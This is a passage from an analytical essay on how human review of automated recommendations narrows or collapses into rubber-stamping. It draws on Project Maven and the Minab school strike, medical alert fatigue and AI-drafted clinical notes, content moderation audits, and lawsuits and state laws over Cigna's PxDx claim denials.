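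The best-known measure of Maven's productivity comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSIS gives no figure for how many targets either group misidentified.

Much of the saving probably came from faster data gathering, which has little to do with judgement. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalls that before such software people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If that held for the Iraq cell, its 2,000 people did about as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people could not match that even if software gathered all their data. The comparison is rough, since the Iraq cell may have had many other tasks, but it suggests that faster data gathering might not explain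 the whole difference. The rest would have to come from software doing part of the analysis or from people doing less of it.

The US military used Maven on a far larger scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as would have been possible before. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

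A rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people work at once and planners can prepare targets long before a war. No public source gives the review time per target, the criteria that reviewers applied or the share of recommendations they rejected. Without at least some of this information, outsiders can't tell whether the review of Maven's output has collapsed.

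### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. Iranian state media put the toll at 182, according to Egypt Independent.

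The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian military base. In March The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* described a military inquiry's preliminary findings. Officers at US Central Command had set the strike's coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, although many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. Investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information.

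Later reports suggest that parts of the government had reason to doubt the old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because the relevant systems were not connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence.

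AI's role in the Iran school strike is disputed. O'Connor writes that media reports citing US officials blame over-reliance on AI, as well as outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Amnesty International USA complained that it had no further information about whether the military used AI in the targeting decision.

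Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but an official said the military needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers. Lawmakers pressed the Pentagon to release the findings in July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By 26 November, O'Connor writes, the Pentagon had still not published them.

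Verification failed at Minab during a campaign fought at great speed, but the case doesn't show that the review was reduced to one criterion, because no public account lists which checks the reviewers made and which they skipped. The role of speed is also uncertain, since the outdated data was already years old when the war began.

The case does reveal a different weakness. Semafor notes that public information identified a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who had only the outdated information, and did not compare new images with old ones, would have had little reason to doubt the target. A reviewer could have asked the right question, whether this was a military building, but looked up the answer in the same old data that had produced the recommendation, and more time would not have helped. Reviewers can keep a criterion on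 the list and apply it every time, yet catch almost no errors with it if their evidence contains the same error as the recommendation.

### The duty to verify

International humanitarian law, the law of war, makes verification a legal duty. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or a civilian object. They must call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross lists the duty to verify as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

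States usually take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military circumstances. A planner who intends to bomb a man in his home that night usually has more time for research than a soldier under fire, who can't do much. Elliott and Cox disagree about how many of the early strikes in Gaza were urgent. A backlog that commanders create by demanding more targets is a weaker excuse for a short review than an approaching rocket, although the law sets no minimum review time.

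Abraham's sources say the one remaining check was whether the target was male. As the IDF's own statement explains, a person is a lawful target if he belongs to an organised armed group or takes a direct part in hostilities. Even if an analyst correctly confirmed that all 37,000 people named were male, this would not show that any of them met either condition.

Whether a failure to verify is a violation depends on what commanders could reasonably have done and known, but better technology may raise that standard. Amnesty International USA argues that the Pentagon, with its advanced means of gathering intelligence, should have collected and verified the information showing that the site in Minab was a school. By the same reasoning, if Maven cuts data collection from hours to minutes, commanders could feasibly spend some of the time saved on verification.

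### Speed and accuracy

Supporters of these systems have a reasonable case. According to CSIS, before Maven, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. A satellite company's technology chief estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through the company's images from a single day. Software can screen images first and direct people to what deserves attention, and Maven can show commanders where civilians are. A tool that compared old and new satellite images might have detected the walls around the Minab school, and a connected database might have brought up the analyst's note.

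CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but reports no error rates to support this. The gains it documents are in speed and staff numbers. RUSI finds that Israel's use of AI in Gaza was also more about speed than accuracy, though the author accepts that such tools could refine targeting.

Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, objects that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. He adds that a design flaw can cause outsized harm when machines do so much to turn intelligence into recommendations. Software with a flawed rule for identifying military buildings can repeat the error across a whole country, while one analyst making the same mistake may misjudge a handful.

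Ben Daniel objects, more basically, that greater precision can be used to justify more strikes. As with a growing review queue, the extra volume can outweigh the gain in accuracy. He also argues that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so approving strikes individually can hide the scale of the killing. His article openly condemns the war, but his point about volume doesn't depend on that.

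Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the decision was right. He is less concerned with whether a person or a machine makes it. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which copies current practice can speed up such errors. He said militaries could ask for tools that help prevent civilian harm, but rarely do.

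Checking afterwards is harder in war than in banking, where an unaffordable loan eventually leads to a default. If an army bombs the wrong man's house and records him as a militant, it will count the error as a success. The analyst who approved the strike can't learn anything from it until someone investigates who the man was, perhaps in a place the army can't reach.

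## Recognising it in medical alerts and AI-drafted notes

Hospitals and clinics log how doctors respond to computer advice, so there is much more data on these decisions than on military ones. Most of it concerns prescribing alerts. When a doctor orders a drug, software compares it with the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines, and shows a warning if a rule matches. The doctor can cancel or change the order, or override the alert by closing it and prescribing the drug anyway.

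A doctor who overrides an alert dismisses the system's recommendation, while the loan reviewer accepts it, but either can respond without considering its content. If a doctor closes a warning about a fatal allergy as quickly as one about a mild rash, the response no longer depends on the alert's content, just as the loan reviewer's approval no longer depends on whether the applicant can afford the repayments.

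Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Doctors described recognising alerts by title, colour or layout and closing them without reading the rest. One said, "It's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel" (an ACD is an advance care directive).

Reading just the title of an alert counts as a surviving check only if some titles lead to a different decision. A doctor who cancels every kind of alert is rubber-stamping, except that the automatic response is to reject rather than approve. A doctor who cancels reminders but stops for allergy warnings is sorting alerts by type, which may be sensible if the reminders are usually irrelevant.

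### Overload or desensitisation

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive so much information, much of it useless, that they struggle to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. Removing useless alerts should reduce overload, while redesigning or retiring old ones should help with desensitisation.

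The study used the records of 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug allergies and interactions. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no clear difference.

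Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders to test whether clinicians became desensitised to them. If they did, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in older patients followed that pattern, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated.

The results therefore favour overload, but six reminders are a small sample. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study by Embi and Leonard in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Some of the Australian doctors also said they had become desensitised. A mistake might make them careful for a while, but the habit tended to return.

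The 30% figure compares clinicians with one another, so it doesn't prove that an extra reminder changes what a particular clinician does. If it does, and the effect stays constant, the number of reminders a clinician accepts per visit is proportional to

*n* × 0.7<sup>*n*</sup>

where *n* is the number shown. This peaks at about three reminders, close to the median of 3.2 that these clinicians received. Going from three to six would reduce the number accepted by about 31%, even though twice as many appeared.

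Simple overload doesn't explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect this reflects something they did not measure, such as patients taking many medicines. The finding about yearly workload also provides little evidence about the coverage ratio, because the researchers had no data on time pressure during a visit.

When clinicians had overridden the first drug alert of a given type for a patient, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats that year, compared with 58.4% when they had accepted the first. A doctor who has established that a patient tolerates a drug has little reason to think it through again a month later. The risk is that the patient's condition has changed and they no longer tolerate it.

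### When an override is correct

Doctors override most drug-allergy alerts. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of 69 articles, includes at least two studies in which the override rate rose. Lin and colleagues found an increase from 68.6% in 2001 to 81.2% in 2006, although they had only 105 alerts for the first year and 420 for the second. Topaz and colleagues found a rise from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013 at two large academic medical centres.

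Doctors often have good reasons for overriding allergy alerts. They commonly explain that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, that the allergy needs only monitoring, or that the benefit outweighs the risk. The software often warns about a whole family of related drugs when only one of them caused a reaction, and many reactions recorded as allergies are ordinary side effects.

Corrections to allergy records don't always last. Rimawi and colleagues followed patients whose records listed a penicillin allergy but whose skin tests were negative. Of the 55 who returned to the medical centre within a year, 20 had the allergy back on their record without proper grounds.

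Légat and colleagues found only one study of what happens to patients after doctors override allergy alerts, and harm in that study was infrequent. They also report that doctors are more likely to accept an alert when the prescribed drug exactly matches the recorded allergy than when it only belongs to the same class, so an alert's content still affects some decisions.

A high override rate can therefore come from good judgement or careless dismissal, which makes it as ambiguous as the Spanish police's 95% approval rate. Ancker and colleagues could not tell the two apart because they didn't check which overrides were appropriate.

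Even a lower override rate can mislead. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been accepting seven alerts in every hundred, and the hospital removed fifty that they always overrode, they would now accept seven in fifty, or 14%, without paying any more attention.

### Reasons chosen from a menu

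Some systems require a reason for each override, which might show whether the doctor thought about the alert. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure. It appeared when the doctor opened the patient's record, with a recommended prescription and blood test already ticked. To continue, the doctor had to accept the alert, postpone it until the next visit, or override it and choose a reason from a menu.

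The alert appeared 1,243 times during the year-long trial. Doctors postponed it 182 times (14.6%) and overrode it 742 times (59.6%), for these reasons:

| Stated reason | Times chosen | Share of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 | 38% |
| Will review chart | 188 | 25% |
| Will discuss with patient | 179 | 24% |
| Other | 81 | 11% |
| Will order different dose | 11 | 1% |

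Samal and colleagues think the three most common reasons suggest that doctors read and understood the recommendation but had sound clinical grounds for waiting. That is plausible, since a doctor may want to repeat a measurement before prescribing another drug. But the same reasons would suit almost any patient at the start of almost any visit. A doctor who hadn't read the recommendation could click "will review chart" and would usually go on to do so.

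The comments that doctors typed themselves are better evidence. One doctor wrote "Angioedema to ACE!", referring to a dangerous swelling caused by the type of drug the alert recommended, and so had clearly considered the advice. Another typed "x". A third wrote "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is this kind of alert).

All three could have clicked the same menu option, so the click alone doesn't record judgement. A hospital could learn more by checking whether the doctor who promised to repeat a measurement did. One of the Australian doctors said nobody had explained how to answer such alerts, so "you just choose something that makes sense".

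Careless clicks can also result in orders the doctor didn't intend. Samal and colleagues found four cases in which a doctor seemed to have ordered and signed for a drug by mistake. One was discovered when the patient noticed losartan, a blood pressure drug, on a medication list and wrote to say they had never taken it.

Yet the alert worked better than you would expect from the override rate. Doctors who saw it ordered treatment in line with its advice in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not, and their patients' blood pressure improved more. Some doctors may have dismissed the alert when it interrupted them and followed the advice later.

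### Messages that doctors approve

When AI drafts a text, the quickest click approves the machine's work, as it does for the loan reviewer. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a typo in the name of a medicine
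- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that the average doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Each of the four errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor caught all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% considered them safe to use.

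Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and left the error in. If those doctors were only adjusting the tone, their review had narrowed in a similar way to the loan reviewer's.

One difference for doctors at work is that they don't have to use the draft. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly low use elsewhere. In one deployment, doctors used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but made substantive changes.

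The simulation may therefore exaggerate how often faulty drafts reach patients, but it is still a warning about the drafts doctors do use. Errors were not rare in the simulation, since more than one in five drafts contained one.

### Notes with something missing

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then reviews and signs. Because the doctor was present, they can check the note against their own memory, which does not depend on the software. A reviewer who sees only the file has no such independent check, and neither does a doctor who signs insurance denials for patients they have never met.

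In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at a Californian health system assessed 356 AI-drafted notes of their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, invented information in 11.5%, and real but inaccurate or misattributed information in 9.3%. About 5% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

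In a separate sample of 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% unedited. That isn't necessarily careless, because 68% of the assessed drafts raised no concerns. It is harder to explain why one doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another 69.3%, although specialty and writing style may account for part of the gap. Users also differed in a British survey, *Ambient AI in primary care*, where 41% said they corrected nearly all of their AI-written documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less.

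Omissions are harder for reviewers to catch than wrong sentences because nothing in the text prompts the reviewer to check. A doctor who reads "no known allergies" can ask whether that is true. But if the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy and the note leaves out allergies, the doctor has to remember that the note should cover them and notice that it doesn't. This takes more effort than reading, and a fluent note can seem complete.

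*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of AI-written notes that found omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences and invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. But 44% of the inventions were serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 16.7% of the omissions. Serious omissions and serious inventions were therefore about equally common, at roughly 0.6% of sentences each, although the first figure is a share of transcript sentences and the second a share of note sentences.

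How common omissions appear also depends on the reviewer. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to audit 565 notes from three commercial scribes and confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of them. Some notes of telephone consultations described a physical examination. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54–86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. The AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one.

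A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI models can detect omissions when they check notes. The researchers took correct notes and removed, added or altered a fact, then tested whether eight versions of an AI checker would score the faulty note below the correct one. Guessing would succeed half the time. The checkers succeeded in 79–94% of cases when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50–63% when one had been removed.

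Asking the AI whether anything was missing didn't help enough to be useful. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best version still found only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

The evidence that people have the same weakness is thin. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) suggests that automation bias may make clinicians less likely to notice missing information than visible mistakes. But Fox and Markham's team points out that doctors in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That comparison involves only four planted errors, too few to settle the question.

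Flagging possible errors may help clinicians, but it doesn't guarantee a correction. *CARE* (2026) describes a trial in which three clinicians reviewed AI summaries with and without automatic flags. With flags, all three identified more of the omissions themselves, but they removed or rewrote only 56% of the sentences with invented content.

### Which errors doctors correct

Most of this evidence suggests that reviewers become less attentive overall, rather than continuing to do one easy check. If the doctors in Biro's simulation had been checking only what was quick and visible, most should have caught the misspelled medicine, but at least 13 of the 20 missed it.

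In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed 217 dictated notes as software transcribed them, professional transcriptionists corrected them, and doctors signed them. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left an obvious mark for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still contained such marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically important. The loan reviewer, who now checks only for blanks, would have caught every one of these marks.

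Overall, though, review removed most of the serious errors. The share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% after speech recognition to 14.7% after the transcriptionists' corrections and 7.8% after the doctors signed. O'Kane and colleagues correctly cite the full drop as evidence that human review works, but most of it came from the transcriptionists' corrections.

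Clinically significant errors still fell from 41 to 21, or by 49%, at the doctors' stage, while other errors fell by only 27%. The doctors were better at correcting the significant errors, which is the opposite of checklist collapse. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* likewise reports that doctors edit AI-written notes most heavily in the assessment and plan, the part that requires the most judgement.

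Doctors seem to have checked some parts of a note much better than others, though. Between the transcriptionists' version and the signed one, medication errors fell from 15 to 6 and diagnosis errors from 21 to 18, while physical examination errors stayed at 15. The numbers are small, but they roughly show the catch rate for each criterion.

It isn't clear that the part the doctors checked best was also the quickest to check. They may have looked at doses carefully because a wrong dose can injure a patient. Memory may also have mattered, because half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature. By then a doctor could still look up a prescription but might not remember exactly what the examination had found.

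## Recognising it in content moderation and insurance claims

Unlike doctors who check notes of their own consultations, content moderators and insurance doctors usually know only what the screen shows them about a case. That may be a few words or codes next to a decision that software has already proposed.

### How a moderator reviews a flagged post

Platforms differ in the details, but a typical review on a large social network has four steps:

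1. A classifier, which is a model that sorts posts into categories, flags a post and suggests a policy label such as "hate speech".
2. The post joins a queue, where a moderator sees it with the label already filled in.
3. The moderator confirms the label, changes it or clears the post, often within seconds.
4. An auditor later re-examines a sample of the moderator's decisions and turns the result into a quality score.

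A post may contain a slur and still be allowed because it is satire, news reporting or counter-speech, which repeats hateful words to condemn them. The moderator therefore has to check the context as well as the wording. Spotting the slur takes a second or two, but recognising satire may require reading the rest of the thread or knowing something about another country's politics.

Paul Barrett's 2020 report for New York University, *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, put Facebook's workload at about three million posts a day for 15,000 moderators. If every moderator worked an eight-hour shift every day, each would review 200 posts, with 2.4 minutes for each post. The actual time per post was shorter because people take days off, and one long video can use up the time for dozens of short posts.

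### What the quality score rewards

Moderators also have an accuracy target. Casey Newton reported in The Verge in 2019 that it was 95% at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix. The behaviour such a target encourages depends on what the auditor compares the decision with.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts as hate speech because it detects a slur in each. Ninety break the rules. Six contain no slur, because the classifier misread a word. The other four contain a slur, but they are satire, reporting or counter-speech. The table shows how three moderators score under three auditing methods.

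| What the moderator does | Auditor applies every criterion | Auditor checks only for the slur | Score counts matches with the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies every criterion | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Checks only for the slur | 96% | 100% | 94% |
| Accepts every label | 90% | 94% | 100% |

The moderator who checks only for the slur is an example of checklist collapse. She catches all six misread words but none of the four errors of context, yet a careful auditor still scores her above the target. If the auditor is as rushed as she is, she gets a perfect score and the most thorough moderator loses four points. Scoring moderators by how often they match the suggested label even rewards approving every suggestion without checking it.

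Small samples make the difference harder to see. If the careful auditor looks at 50 of her decisions, about two will involve context, and there is a 13% chance that none will.

A pre-filled label can also influence moderators who aren't thinking about their score. Dratsch's mammogram experiment supports the general claim that suggestions influence reviewers, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is in moderation.

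### When moderators miss the context

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions, has ruled on cases where reviewers missed the context. In 2021 an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional shell weaving, about the abuse of Indigenous children in Canadian residential schools. Its title, "Kill the Indian/Save the Man", alluded to the thinking behind the schools. Meta's automated system flagged the post as possible hate speech, a moderator removed it, and a second moderator upheld the removal on appeal. The Board called the post a clear example of counter-speech.

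In an earlier case that year, a user had adapted a popular meme to mock the Turkish government's position on the Armenian genocide. One moderator thought it broke the hate speech rule, while another chose the rule on cruel and insensitive content. Both missed the satire, but an audit of label choice could still have marked one of them correct. The Board told Facebook to give moderators enough time to assess satire, access to local experts, and an incentive to escalate posts they were unsure about.

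Both cases are consistent with moderators noticing offensive words without considering why they were used. But the Board selects a handful of cases from a huge number of appeals, and its rulings don't show what those moderators checked. They may have considered the context and misunderstood it. After the wampum case, the Board recommended that Meta measure accuracy on the exceptions for art and for speech about human rights violations. Those figures would come much closer than an overall accuracy score to measuring how often reviewers catch errors about context.

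European law requires less. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and the largest platforms must break these down by language. They don't have to give separate figures for satire or reporting. Platforms can't decide users' complaints about removals by automated means alone, but the Act sets no minimum time for human review.

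Some platforms are cutting moderation staff. In August 2025 the BBC reported that TikTok had put hundreds of British moderation jobs at risk as it moved towards AI, and that automation already accounted for more than 85% of the posts it removed for breaking its rules. If software takes the clear cases, the remaining queue will be shorter, but a larger share of its posts will probably depend on context. A manager who sets staffing by the old average time per post will then allow reviewers too little time.

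### Cigna's batches of denials

The best-known insurance case involves simpler software and much larger gaps between the official review process and what reportedly happened. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of the US health insurer Cigna that drew on internal records and interviews with former staff.

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that treatment, the system pays. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, to sign the denial. According to ProPublica, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to do 50 at a time.

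At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that speed. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, review coverage policies and apply their expertise. Even at four minutes per claim, reviewing all 300,000 this way would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full-time for the two months.

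The shortage of time was part of the design. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said reviewing each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more doctors. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the bills, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them.

The Cigna case doesn't fit checklist collapse well because, for at least some treatments, there was no fuller review to shrink. Before Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list, it paid every claim for that test without opening the file. It expected the change to produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial.

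The doctors' part looks more like rubber-stamping, because nothing in the reporting suggests that they applied any criterion themselves. The software made the only remaining check, which was whether the codes matched. The process as a whole still rested on that one quick criterion, yet patients received letters, signed by a doctor, stating that their treatment was not medically necessary.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, got one of these denial letters for a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified. The second Cigna doctor presumably spent longer than 1.2 seconds on the case, but applied a rule that a patient with a first deficiency could hardly meet.

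Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. If one in ten of the 300,000 denials were wrong, and 5% of those patients appealed, Cigna would learn of 1,500 of its 30,000 errors. Patients or clinics would bear the cost of the rest, so a calculation that counts only the insurer's costs can make review look unnecessary.

### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) called the coverage inaccurate and said the process speeds up payments to clinicians. In a list of "key facts", Cigna added that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, applies only after treatment, and uses simple code matching without AI or algorithms. Clinicians can correct a code and resubmit the claim, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service.

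Several of these points are persuasive. A wrong code is often a clerical error the clinic can fix, and nobody loses access to a treatment they have already had. Vitamin D tests qualify under more than 200 diagnosis codes, so the rule isn't as crude as it may sound.

Cigna also says that 94% of the claims subject to PxDx are approved automatically, but the dispute is about what the doctors do with the other 6%. Cigna has not published how often a doctor rejects a proposed denial, which is the relevant number. In its reply, Cigna says that medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match", while Muney told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them.

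### What the signature can attest to

In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing by both sides, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. Cigna says directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

Nobody could do that separately for each claim in 1.2 seconds. A person who reads four words a second would read about five words in that time. But a doctor could make one judgement for a whole batch. If 50 claims pair the same test with the same diagnosis, she can check once that the policy excludes this combination. By signing, she would then attest that the rule is medically sound and take responsibility for applying it 50 times. Even that would take more than ten seconds, unless she had studied the rule beforehand. The public accounts don't establish whether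 Cigna grouped claims this way.

A signature on such a batch doesn't show that anyone considered the individual patient. The doctor would not know whether the clinic had entered the wrong code or the patient's history made the test necessary. If she had not examined the rule either, her signature would show only that someone with a medical licence had authorised the denials.

### Slower reviews at the same company

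Cigna doctors also reviewed more expensive requests one at a time, usually after a nurse had recommended a denial. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a medical director who read the files closely and fell behind her colleagues. In one file, she found that a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby. In another, a nurse had recommended against a neck ultrasound when the injury was to the hip. A reviewer who relied on the nurse's summary would have had no reason to question either recommendation.

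In early 2022, Cigna's dashboard listed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna called this the average time its doctors took, while Day and others understood it as a maximum. Each doctor also had a score, and Rucker and Armstrong reproduced most of the scores by multiplying the number of cases by the time allotted for each and dividing by the hours worked.

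This is the inverse of the coverage ratio, with Cigna's allotted time in place of the time a full review takes. If a full review took twelve minutes, a doctor who scored 100% would have had time for only a third of it. Day's managers told her to score at least 70%, which would allow just under six minutes per prior authorisation. She asked how often appeals overturned the directors' decisions, and said nobody would tell her.

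Day and another former director said that colleagues used the term "click and close" for pasting in the nurse's wording and moving on. Cigna said it did not know the term and would not tolerate the practice. It described Day as a disgruntled former employee, denied that the dashboard measured individual speed, and argued that denials take longer than approvals because they require deeper review. The former directors said denials were quicker, because the nurse had already written the reasons.

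Their accounts are evidence of haste and of pressure to accept recommendations, although these recommendations came from nurses rather than software. The accounts don't identify one criterion that the faster doctors still applied.

### What the courts have done

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits but let parts of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*). The patients' plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its PxDx algorithm met this requirement because doctors used it. The judge rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

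California law also allows only a qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly "cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". At this stage a court generally must assume that the allegations are true, so the judge did not find that the doctors worked at that speed. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether some services are medically necessary.

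Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about PxDx, because Cigna produced evidence that the system had not handled their claims and they had no evidence that it had. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes this as a wider obstacle for patients who sue insurers. From outside, a denial made after careful review can look the same as one made in a batch.

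By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed 29 October for the patients' request to sue on behalf of a larger group, and the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) reports that a separate suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict algorithm has also survived a major challenge.

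### What legislators have done

A congressional committee and the Labor Department opened inquiries into PxDx. ProPublica reported that the committee's chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, warned Cigna in a letter that the process might be making policyholders pay for care that their insurance should cover.

States have gone further. Four passed laws on AI and insurance denials in 2025, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), and RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven more in 2026. Most of these laws require a qualified person to make or approve the final decision on a denial.

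Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since the end of June 2026, is among the stricter laws on insurance denials. A medical director must review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on recommendations "from any other source". That wording covers a nurse's advice as well as software, so an insurer can't avoid the rule by arguing that code matching isn't AI. Signing a batch of denials unread would clearly break the law, but it sets no minimum review time and doesn't list what the director must examine.

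Iowa prohibits using AI as the "sole basis" for denying a prior authorisation request, and Georgia has a similar rule for coverage decisions. These laws may work better against rubber-stamping than against checklist collapse. A reviewer who confirms the patient's name and date of birth, then accepts everything else, could claim that the decision did not rest on AI alone. Georgia also requires review and approval by a licensed clinician, but this doesn't settle how much the clinician has to check.

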